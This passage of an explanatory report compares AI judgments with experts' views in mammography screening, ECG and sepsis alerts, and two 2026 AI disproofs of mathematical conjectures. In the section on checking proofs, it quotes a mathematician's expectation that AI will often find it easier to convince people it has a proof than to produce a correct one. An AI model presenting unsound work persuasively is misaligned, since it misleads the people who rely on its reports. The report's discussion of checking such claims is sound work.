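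AI-supported reading found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, but only about 2 fewer appeared before the next screening. Doctors might have found the other 12 at the next screening or later, in which case finding them earlier would still be useful, or those cancers might never have caused symptoms. MASAI did not measure breast cancer deaths or the detection of harmless tumors, so its results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

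Emily Ambinder and colleagues at Johns Hopkins Medicine found no significant gain from the AI tool Transpara. They compared 21,630 3D mammograms from before its introduction with 24,520 from afterwards, each read by one radiologist. The recall rate was 12.3% before and 12.8% after, and cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 before and 7.0 after, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*.

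This result does not contradict MASAI. With this many women, it is consistent with a true effect anywhere from about 1.2 fewer to 1.8 more cancers detected per 1,000, which includes MASAI's gain of 1.4. The women also came from different years and were not randomly assigned. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in a prospective Korean study, also with single readers, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000.

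The American figures also show how often radiologists override the program. It put 3.8% of the mammograms, about 930, in its highest category, elevated risk. The radiologists recalled only 36% of those women and cleared the other 600 or so. Some of the women they cleared may yet develop cancer, so the number of mistaken overrides won't be known without follow-up.

### When the AI misses the cancer

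Radiologists who see the AI's output may also defer to it when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, while very experienced readers dropped from 82% to 46%.

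*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested Lunit's AI software with ten readers from Britain's screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without the AI, then read the same 60 with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The median reader caught 71% of these without the AI and 39% with it.

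The readers also looked less intently, fixing their gaze on 0.44 points per second when the AI had missed the cancer versus 0.47 when reading unaided. The difference is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so many readers may have looked at the tumor but trusted the absence of an AI mark over their own suspicion.

Wrongly marking healthy cases did much less damage than the opposite error. In 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example with three false marks. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman without the AI, and only two did with it. The marks' low scores, 35% at most, may have reassured them.

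The experiment exaggerates how often this happens in practice. The researchers chose cases so that the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers, whereas Transpara missed 13 of 115 in Germany. All the readers also worked unaided first, so anything else that changed between the sessions would look like an effect of the AI. By contrast, in an eye-tracking study that RSNA describes, 12 radiologists examined mammograms from 150 women and were more accurate with AI, and they spent longer looking at the areas that contained tumors.

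Both effects can be real. If an AI misses 11 of every 100 cancers, as in Germany, and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points, as in the British experiment, readers would miss three or four more cancers in every 100. Raising their sensitivity on the other 89 by four points would offset that loss, and a larger improvement would produce a net gain like MASAI's. But the women harmed would not be the same women who benefit. If other programs miss the same kinds of tumor as Transpara did in Germany, many of the women whose cancers radiologists overlooked because of the AI would have triple-negative disease.

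## Heart tracings, sepsis alerts and the meaning of a false alarm

Doctors call an alarm a false positive when the test they use to check it does not find the condition. Some false positives are errors, but others are early warnings, as when an AI marks a spot on a mammogram where a tumor appears years later. Two systems used in hospitals have each produced thousands of false positives. One reads heart tracings for signs of a weak heart, and the other warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs.

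### Heart tracings and normal ultrasounds

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. It is cheap and common, but it doesn't directly show how well the heart pumps. Doctors check that with an ultrasound scan, which measures the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A healthy heart pumps out at least 50%. People with a much lower figure may feel well, even though early treatment would help them.

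In 2019 Zachi Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published a neural network in Nature Medicine that uses only an ECG to detect a weak heart, defined as an ejection fraction of 35% or lower. They trained it on 44,959 patients who had had both an ECG and an echocardiogram, then tested it on 52,870 others. According to Physician's Weekly, it flagged 86.3% of the patients with a weak heart and cleared 85.7% of the rest. About 8% of the test group had a weak heart (Mayo Clinic, 2019), which implies roughly 3,700 correct flags and 7,000 false ones.

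The review *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports that 59% of the falsely flagged patients had an ejection fraction between 35% and 49%, which is below normal but above the study's cut-off.

Among patients without a weak heart, those the network had flagged later developed one at 4.1 times the rate of those it had cleared. This figure is a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly two groups develop a condition, counting at each moment only people who don't yet have it. Paul Friedman, who led the research, said in Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2019) that the network presumably detects subtle electrical changes that precede the muscle weakness.

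The network had classified these people's hearts as weak on that day, and the ultrasound showed that they were not, so the later illness did not make the original judgment right. The follow-up supports a different claim, that these people were at higher risk, but the researchers had not trained the network to predict risk.

A ratio also doesn't show how many people fell ill. The best evidence on that comes from *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, in which König, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) tested another team's network on patients in Leipzig, Germany. About 2,830 of the patients had a normal ejection fraction at first and a second ultrasound at least three months later. By then 4.2% of them, about 120 people, had an ejection fraction below 40%. The hazard ratio was 4.04 (95% confidence interval 2.84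 to 5.77), close to Mayo's. About 9 in 100 flagged patients developed a weak heart, compared with about 2 in 100 of the others.

König and colleagues used the follow-up results to choose the cut-off for a flag, which may exaggerate the ratio. Their cut-off was also lower than the one that worked best for diagnosis, so a clinic using the network to find weak hearts would flag fewer people than they did.

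Two other studies used different patients and outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* followed people with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* used a simpler ECG and followed everyone for two years. The table covers only patients whose first ultrasound showed no weakness of the heart.

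| Patients | Follow-up | Outcome | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig | Median 343 days | Weak heart | 9% | 2% |
| Left bundle branch block | Median 117 days | Weak heart | 38% | 8.5% |
| Single-lead ECG | Two years | Major cardiac event or death | 27.2% | 11.9% |

The 38% is an estimate from a curve, and half the patients had less than four months of follow-up, so it depends heavily on the few who were followed longest.

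Some flagged patients had other heart problems that the ejection fraction doesn't capture. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography Identifies Patients With Normal Ejection Fraction at Risk*, Naser, Lee and colleagues (2024) found some abnormality on the ultrasound in 97% of flagged Mayo patients with a normal ejection fraction. That figure means little without the rate among unflagged patients, who often have abnormalities too. *Application of Artificial Intelligence to the ECG* (Noseworthy, 2024) gives a fairer comparison, with at least moderate valve disease in 15.1% of the falsely flagged patients and 7.9% of those the network had cleared. Noseworthy and the Mayo Clinic have licensed such programs to a company, so the independent result from Leipzig is especially useful.

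### What doctors did with the flags

Noseworthy also reports on EAGLE, a randomized trial of the Mayo network in primary care. The network analyzed the ECGs of 22,641 adults with no known heart failure, but only half of the 120 care teams received the results. It flagged 6% of patients in each group. Teams that received the results diagnosed a low ejection fraction, defined in the trial as 50% or less, in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% for the other teams.

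The trial also shows how often the network was right when doctors would not otherwise have investigated. Informed teams ordered an ultrasound for 49.6% of flagged patients, and uninformed teams for 38.1%. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* reports that 22.1% of the informed teams' ultrasounds and 22.7% of the uninformed teams' found an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The informed teams therefore ordered 11.5 more ultrasounds per 100 flagged patients and found 2.3 more weak hearts. About one in five of the additional ultrasounds found a weak heart, nearly the same proportion as when doctors ordered ultrasounds without seeing the flag.

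That estimate is imprecise because it comes from a difference of fewer than 20 patients. Half of the flagged patients in the informed group had no ultrasound, so nobody knows how many of those flags were right.

AI also increased diagnoses in two later trials. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, a 2026 analysis that combines them with EAGLE, covers 37,467 people in the United States, Taiwan and Nigeria and finds 36% more new diagnoses with AI (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%). However, *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a 2026 review, notes that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to show whether more diagnoses lead to better outcomes for patients.

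### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold that the hospital sets.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in a 2021 *JAMA Internal Medicine* study. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model caught 33% of those cases and issued alerts on 18% of all patients. Of the patients with an alert, 12% had sepsis during the rest of their stay, so staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.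 Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians intervened. The model was therefore trained to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of cases, would miss more. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is about 7% of the sepsis cases, the same share that the researchers said the model had caught and clinicians had missed. The model raised alerts on 18% of nearly 40,000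 stays, or about 7,000, so roughly one alert in 40 identified a case that clinicians had missed.

Later work cast doubt on even some of the correct alerts. The model's first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

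Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the first version flagged 7 to 14 patients for each true case, and the second flagged 4 to 8. The second version's correct alerts came a median of 2 to 10 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the health system. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the original.

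### Why the false alarms looked alike

When an ECG algorithm or a sepsis alert flags a patient who doesn't appear to have the condition, it gives no reason that the doctor can check. The record of past alarms doesn't help much either. In *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, a 2026 test at four American sites, 30.5% of flagged patients had a weak heart, so even a good ECG network is wrong about most of the people it flags.

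Sepsis develops over hours, so an alert that looks false at first would usually have had time to prove correct by the end of the hospital stay. In the Michigan study, 12% of patients with an alert developed sepsis during the rest of their stay. The study's other figures imply a rate of about 6% among patients without an alert. Patients with an alert were therefore about twice as likely to develop sepsis, but part of that difference may reflect what doctors already suspected.

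A heart can take years to weaken, so neither a normal ultrasound nor a year without illness rules out an early warning. The evidence that some of the ECG's false alarms were early warnings comes from comparing groups, so it can't show which of the nine in every 100 flagged Leipzig patients were ill because of something already present in the first ECG.

### Follow-up that separates a warning from an error

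Researchers need to follow unflagged people too, over a period fixed in advance. Suppose 3% of people develop a condition each year and the alarm flags people at random. About 14% of the flagged people will still develop it within five years, and about 26% within ten, so a study that followed only them could make the alarm look better by waiting longer. The unflagged group would have the same rates, which would show that the alarm is worthless.

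The choice of period also matters for sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored Epic's second version in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays:

- **By stay.** For patients with sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. This gave 6 false alerts for each true one.
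- **By prediction.** At every hour of the stay, they took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. This gave 24 false alerts for each true one.

The first method relies on knowing when sepsis began, which no doctor knows when an alert arrives. It also leaves out false alerts from earlier in the stays of patients who later developed sepsis. The second method is closer to what staff experience, but its result depends on the choice of eight hours.

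A fair comparison also requires both groups to have the same follow-up examination. Only about 15% of the Leipzig patients had a second ultrasound, and doctors usually repeat a scan when something worries them. The rates of 9% and 2% are therefore probably too high for people in general, and the ratio between them could be off in either direction.

Finally, the comparison should account for what doctors already know. In the single-lead study, flagged patients had 3.37 times the rate of major cardiac events, but adjusting for differences between the groups reduced this to 1.93. Both ratios include patients whose hearts were already weak. An ECG network may partly detect that a person is old or ill, which the doctor already knows. In Leipzig, the network's output still predicted later heart weakness after König and colleagues accounted for age, sex and the first ejection fraction, so it added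 information beyond those three factors.

### When treatment removes the evidence

A useful alarm can look wrong because it leads doctors to give treatment that prevents the illness it predicted. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 flagged patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, compared with 40 of 1,000 unflagged patients. If the alarm leads doctors to give early antibiotics that protect 60 of the 100, each group will have 40 cases, and the alarm will look worthless even though it helped prevent 60.

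Acting on an alert can also make it look right. The standard definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used requires signs of organ failure, a laboratory culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order the culture and the drugs, a patient whose organs are failing for another reason may count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They are somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis rates did not change when the second version replaced the first. However, prevented cases would lower the rate and mislabeled ones would raise it, so the two effects could cancel out.

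The definition also excludes patients with sepsis who never receive a culture and antibiotics. If the model flags such a patient and doctors wrongly ignore the alert, the study records a false alarm.

When a system runs silently, doctors don't see its scores, so its alerts can't change treatment. Tuttle and colleagues used data from such a period. Silent running doesn't solve the problem of cases that doctors never recognize, and hospitals are reluctant to switch off an alarm they rely on. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently for this reason, since the hospitals were using the alerts in patient care.

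EAGLE's design offers a way around this, because the network scored every patient but only half the teams saw the result. The flagged patients of the uninformed teams show what happens when nobody acts on a flag, and the difference between the two halves shows the effect of acting on it. Testing whether the flags help patients would require keeping the two groups separate long enough to count heart failure and deaths as well as diagnoses. Doctors would then have to leave some flagged people uninvestigated for years, which becomes harder to justify as the evidence for the flags improves.

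## Two conjectures that AI disproved in 2026

In 2026 AI models disproved two famous conjectures, one that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about points in the plane and one from 1939 about polynomials. Mathematicians had failed to settle either for decades, but they could check both answers themselves. Nobody has to wait years to learn whether a mathematical claim is right, and acting on the claim can't change whether it is true.

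### How often one distance can occur

Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because each interior point has four neighbors one unit away and each pair involves two points.

A finer grid can have more pairs of points one unit apart. If neighboring points are a fifth of a unit apart, each point is one unit from the points five steps away along its row or column. It is also one unit from the points three steps away along one axis and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point then has 12 partners instead of four, which gives about 6*n* pairs. On a grid with spacing 1/√*m*, a point has as many partners as there are ways to write *m* as a sum of two squares, counting different orders and signs separately. There are 16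 ways for *m* = 65 and 32 for *m* = 1,105.

By choosing *m* with many suitable prime factors, Erdős obtained *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n* pairs, where *c* is a constant. As *n* grows, log log *n* increases very slowly but without limit, so the exponent falls toward 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can give essentially more pairs. The best proven limit is much weaker. In 1984, Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter showed that the number of pairs grows no faster than *n* to the power 4/3.

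The conjecture seemed safe because nobody had improved on the grid for nearly 80 years and, according to OpenAI (2026), mathematicians had proved that most other ways of measuring distance in the plane obey a similar limit. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers gives another reason in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI. If no distance can occur much more than *n* times among *n* points, the points must have nearly *n* different distances between them. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved that consequence, so Gowers expected a proof of the conjecture eventually, although a false conjecture can also have true consequences.

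Gowers had thought a little about the problem, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Alon and colleagues write that perhaps most experts believed it. These recollections date from after the disproof, but Erdős had stated his belief in the conjecture in print for decades, while offering $500 for a proof or disproof. Expert opinion from before the disproof is therefore unusually well documented.

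### OpenAI's construction

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture during a test on a collection of Erdős's problems. The model's construction generalizes the grid.

Mathematicians can treat the grid point (*a*, *b*) as the complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. In this number system 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which lies exactly one unit from zero. These are the three steps and four steps on the grid of fifths. Primes such as 13 and 17 also factor this way and supply more such numbers. Erdős kept to one number system and used more and more primes. OpenAI's model used a fixed set of primes and larger and larger number systems. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, the construction has four steps:

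1. Choose a number system in which each number corresponds to a list of *f* complex numbers, not just one. The numbers then form a grid in a space of 2*f* dimensions.
2. Make sure that one fixed prime, such as 101, breaks into as many factors as the system allows. Combining these factors in different ways gives numbers whose *f* entries all lie exactly one unit from zero. The count of such numbers grows exponentially with *f*.
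3. Make the grid fine enough to contain those numbers, and take all its points whose entries lie within a fixed distance of some center.
4. Keep only one entry of each point, which gives a set of points in the plane. Any two that differ by one of the numbers from step 2 are exactly one unit apart.

Suppose step 3 yields *A*ᶠ points, which have an average of *B*ᶠ partners inside the chosen region. Then *n* = *A*ᶠ, and the number of pairs is half of *n* × *B*ᶠ, which grows like *n* to the power 1 + (log *B*)/(log *A*). This exponent doesn't shrink as *f* increases. Finding infinitely many number systems in which *B* stays above 1 is difficult because the grid usually gets sparser as the system gets larger. Work by Golod and Shafarevich, well known to number theorists, provides such systems.

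OpenAI's proof shows that the exponent stays above 1 but gives no figure. The simplified version puts it about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1. Will Sawin of Princeton University raised that margin to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026), and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (Emmerich, 2026) improved it slightly by tuning Sawin's parameters. Even with Sawin's exponent, doubling the guaranteed number of partners per point takes about 2 × 10²¹ times as many points. The disproof settles Erdős's conjecture, but his question remains open because the true exponent could be anywhere from about 1.014 to 4/3.

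### How mathematicians checked it and reacted

According to Sawin, Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and his colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Sellke and Sawhney also asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to check it, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. The nine outside mathematicians then wrote their own proof, which takes only a few pages. One of them, Victor Wang, thought people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer argument. Sawin's improvement is further evidence that the proof is correct, because he had to rework every step with explicit numbers.

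When Gowers first heard the news, on a video call with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, he thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, had put this one on a top-ten list on April 16 and was surprised that AI solved it a month later. He was less surprised when he heard that the result was a counterexample.

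According to Sawin, experts missed it because using more and more primes in any one larger number system gives exactly Erdős's growth rate, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size and failed. He had thought of using systems of growing size, but they often don't work out and the calculations are intimidating. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, but that nobody had any reason to assemble them for it. Arul Shankar, who read the model's written reasoning, reports that the model spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample.

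### A map that merges three points

The 1939 conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, calculating each output by adding and multiplying. For example, one polynomial map turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another undoes it by turning (*u*, *v*) into (*u* − *v*², *v*).

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map magnifies a tiny region around a point, with a minus sign if the map also mirrors the region. In the example it is 1 everywhere. If one polynomial map can be undone by another, its determinant is the same nonzero number at every point. Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether, conversely, every polynomial map with a constant, nonzero determinant can be undone by another polynomial map. A nonzero determinant guarantees that the map never sends two points to the same place if they are close enough together, but it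 doesn't obviously rule this out for distant points. Similarly, when a spiral ramp is seen from directly above, points on different floors overlap but neighboring points don't.

According to MathWorld's *Jacobian Conjecture*, at least five published proofs of the conjecture turned out to be wrong. Many mathematicians evidently hoped it was true, but there is less evidence of what experts believed than there is for the unit-distance problem. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), the mathematician John D. Cook reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, told him opinion had been divided. In the same reply, Claude told him that nobody had found a counterexample, although someone had found one two days earlier.

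On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the conjecture was false. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces his post, which thanks a colleague, Akhil Mathew, for asking about the problem and Claude Fable 5 for working on it during that day's World Cup final. The post gives a map with three inputs and these three outputs:

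- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Two inputs with the same output are enough to show that nothing can undo the map, and this one has three.

| Input (*x*, *y*, *z*) | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
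| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

The remaining step is to check the determinant, which combines the nine rates at which the three outputs change with the three inputs. The rates at the input (0, 0, −1/4) are as follows.

| | Change with *x* | Change with *y* | Change with *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second output | −3/4 | 1 | 0 |
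| Third output | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The determinant adds and subtracts products that take one number from each row and each column. Only one such product is nonzero here, 1 × 1 × 2, and it has a minus sign, so the determinant is −2. The same calculation with the nine general formulas covers every point at once. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that for polynomials of this degree the result could have about 1,300 terms besides the constant. All of them cancel, leaving −2.

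A computer check confirmed the result within a day. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg that the Lean check was complete by the time he woke the next morning (*Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, 2026). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks the map in another proof-checking program, Isabelle, and extends it to any larger number of variables by leaving the additional ones unchanged. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

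Mathew complained to Roytburg that people could check the counterexample was correct, but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". An explanation followed within days. In Tao's version, the map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to give a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same cubic. If the cubic changes slightly, each factor also changes only slightly, so it stays clear which one was the linear polynomial. Nearby inputs therefore never give the same cubic, provided that the linear polynomial isn't also a factor of the quadratic. Tao still had no fully satisfying explanation of why a suitable set of these linear and quadratic pairs can be described with exactly three free coordinates.

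According to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026), another mathematician, Gallagher, published an infinite family of counterexamples the day after Alpöge's post. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, then found an elementary way to reach essentially the same map as Alpöge's by making the simplest choice at each step (*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen, 2026). However, he had Alpöge's map to guide him, and he writes that his starting idea had at first seemed too much to hope for.

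### Ten problems that already had solutions

An earlier claim that AI had solved open Erdős problems was false. In October 2025, Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing publications that solved them. Mein-MMO's *AI seemed to have found “solutions for ten previously unsolved problems”* dates Sellke's post to October 17, the same day Bloom corrected the claim. Weil deleted his post.

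Bloom refuted Weil's claim that the solutions were new, though the solutions themselves were not in dispute. His website may list a problem as open only because he hasn't come across a solution. Others made the same mistake with better intentions. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof of Problem 333 and said the problem was possibly the first on the list that a language model had solved on its own. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that within hours another user pointed to a solution Erdős had published in 1977. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind solved four problems from Bloom's list and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

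It is harder to establish that a solution is new than that it is correct, because a proof can be checked from start to finish but a literature search can always miss a paper. There was little doubt that the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture was new, because so many specialists had worked on the problem that they would have noticed an earlier published disproof.

### Hard to find, easy to check

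Nobody could have found the Jacobian map by blind trial and error. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try. Checking one map takes a page or two of algebra, whereas nobody could repeat Belle's exhaustive chess calculation by hand. Alpöge's post didn't explain how Claude had found the map, but the map can be checked without knowing that.

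The unit-distance proof was harder to check. Gowers writes that he lacks the background in number theory to assess it in detail, so he relied on colleagues with that background who had followed the reasoning and could explain it, rather than on the model.

Other mathematical results can be much harder to check than these. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a single map, whereas a proof would have had to cover every possible map, and incorrect proofs were published repeatedly. Wood expects that AI will often find it easier to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one. She also notes that the unit-distance result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. That record matters when judging a claim nobody has checked, but Alpöge's map would be correct no matter how many wrong ones Claude had produced first.

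Gowers had thought Erdős's conjecture was unlikely to be false, and he would have had good reason to keep thinking so if OpenAI's model had reported that it was false without giving a construction. But the model did give one, and once specialists had checked it, neither his earlier opinion nor the model's reliability mattered.

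## How the cases compare and what studies of overrides add

Specialists settled the disputes over the unit-distance and Jacobian conjectures by checking the mathematics. Most other cases took longer to settle or ended with less certainty. In the last column of the table, "none" means that nobody has counted the comparable disagreements.

| Case | System's judgment | Experts' view at the time | What settled it | Delay | Verdict | Denominator |
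|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, 1990 | Chinook's tenth move keeps an advantage | Tinsley: a mistake | Later play and Chinook's own falling evaluation | Several moves | Refuted, without proof | None |
| Chess ending, 1983 | Two bishops beat a knight | Usually a draw once the defender builds the fortress | Tablebase | None | Vindicated | Every position in the ending |
| Go, move 37, 2016 | The shoulder hit is good | Many professionals: a mistake | Later, stronger engines | About 3 years | Sound, but probably not the only good move | None |
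| Go, move 79, 2016 | AlphaGo has a 70% chance of winning | Some commentators: Lee's wedge wins by force | AlphaGo's falling estimate and later analysis | 8 moves, then years | Partly settled | None |
| Go problem 120, 2019 | White wins by 2 | Black wins by 3 | Nothing yet | 7 years so far | Unsettled | None |
| Go, ring positions, 2022 | KataGo's ring is safe | Pelrine: the ring is doomed | Capture of the ring | A few moves | Refuted | Only games against an adversary |
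| Protein T1029, 2020 | A different fold from the laboratory's | The laboratory's fold | New analysis of the same measurements | About a year | Vindicated on the overall fold | 93 contest predictions |
| Protein T1027, 2020 | One helix fills the core pocket | Another helix does | The original measurements | About a year | Refuted on the main shape | The same 93 predictions |
| Hurricane Melissa's track, October 22, 2025 | An early turn toward Hispaniola | A slower path offshore | The storm's position | 3 days | Refuted | Nearly all 2025 forecasts |
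| Hurricane Melissa's strength, October 25, 2025 | About 80% of forecasts reach Category 5 | A peak 2 knots short of it | Winds at landfall | 3 days | Vindicated, by a small margin | Nearly all 2025 forecasts |
| Mammograms, Germany, 2023–24 | 861 scans are suspicious | Two radiologists cleared each one | Review meeting, then further tests | Not reported | 10 vindicated, most never followed up | 15,356 women |
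| Heart tracings, Leipzig | The heart is weak | Ultrasound: normal | A second ultrasound | About a year | Refuted as a diagnosis, 9% right as a warning | Yes, but only 15% had a second scan |
| Sepsis alerts, Michigan | High risk of sepsis | Mostly unrecorded | Criteria for sepsis in the patient's record | Hours to days | 12% vindicated | Nearly 40,000 hospital stays |
| Unit distances, 2026 | The conjecture is false | Most thought it true | A proof that specialists checked | The time needed to check it | Vindicated | None |
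| Jacobian conjecture, 2026 | The conjecture is false | Probably divided | Direct calculation, then Lean | A day | Vindicated | None |

The cases exclude Deep Blue's bishop move because Kasparov disputed where it came from, not whether it was good. They are not a random sample, so adding up the verdicts would not show how often AI is right in such disputes.

### Firm evidence and full counts

Cases where the evidence clearly settles who was right rarely come with a good count of all the AI's judgments, including the wrong ones. The two disproofs are as certain as anything in the table, but nobody has published how often AI models wrongly claim that a conjecture is false. In medicine, researchers have counted thousands of flags, but they judge them by later diagnoses, which can't show exactly what was visible at the time.

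A larger count does not solve this problem. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that 38% of interval cancers in Norway followed a scan that the AI had ranked among the most suspicious 10%, and 8.1% followed a scan in the top 1%. A random score would have given 10% and 1%, so the AI was clearly detecting something. But the researchers didn't check whether it had marked the place where the cancer later appeared, and in the smaller study of 46 interval cancers, many of the marks were in the wrong place.

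Hurricane forecasts have clear outcomes, and nearly all of them are counted, so their record can support specific advice, such as relying on DeepMind's model more for a storm's track than for its strength.

### Experts who had already seen the model's answer

Tinsley objected to Chinook's move before the program's evaluation changed, and the German radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Papin, by contrast, could see DeepMind's forecasts when he wrote his own.

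When experts can revise their judgments after seeing a model's answer, most of their disagreements with it can disappear from the record. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images of the ear, then saw an AI's recommendations and could change their answers. Their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's 499 times. They accepted the recommendation in 395 of those cases and rejected it in 104, so a study that recorded only final diagnoses would have missed about four-fifths of the original disagreements. The AI was right in 96% of the cases where clinicians accepted its recommendation over their own diagnosis.

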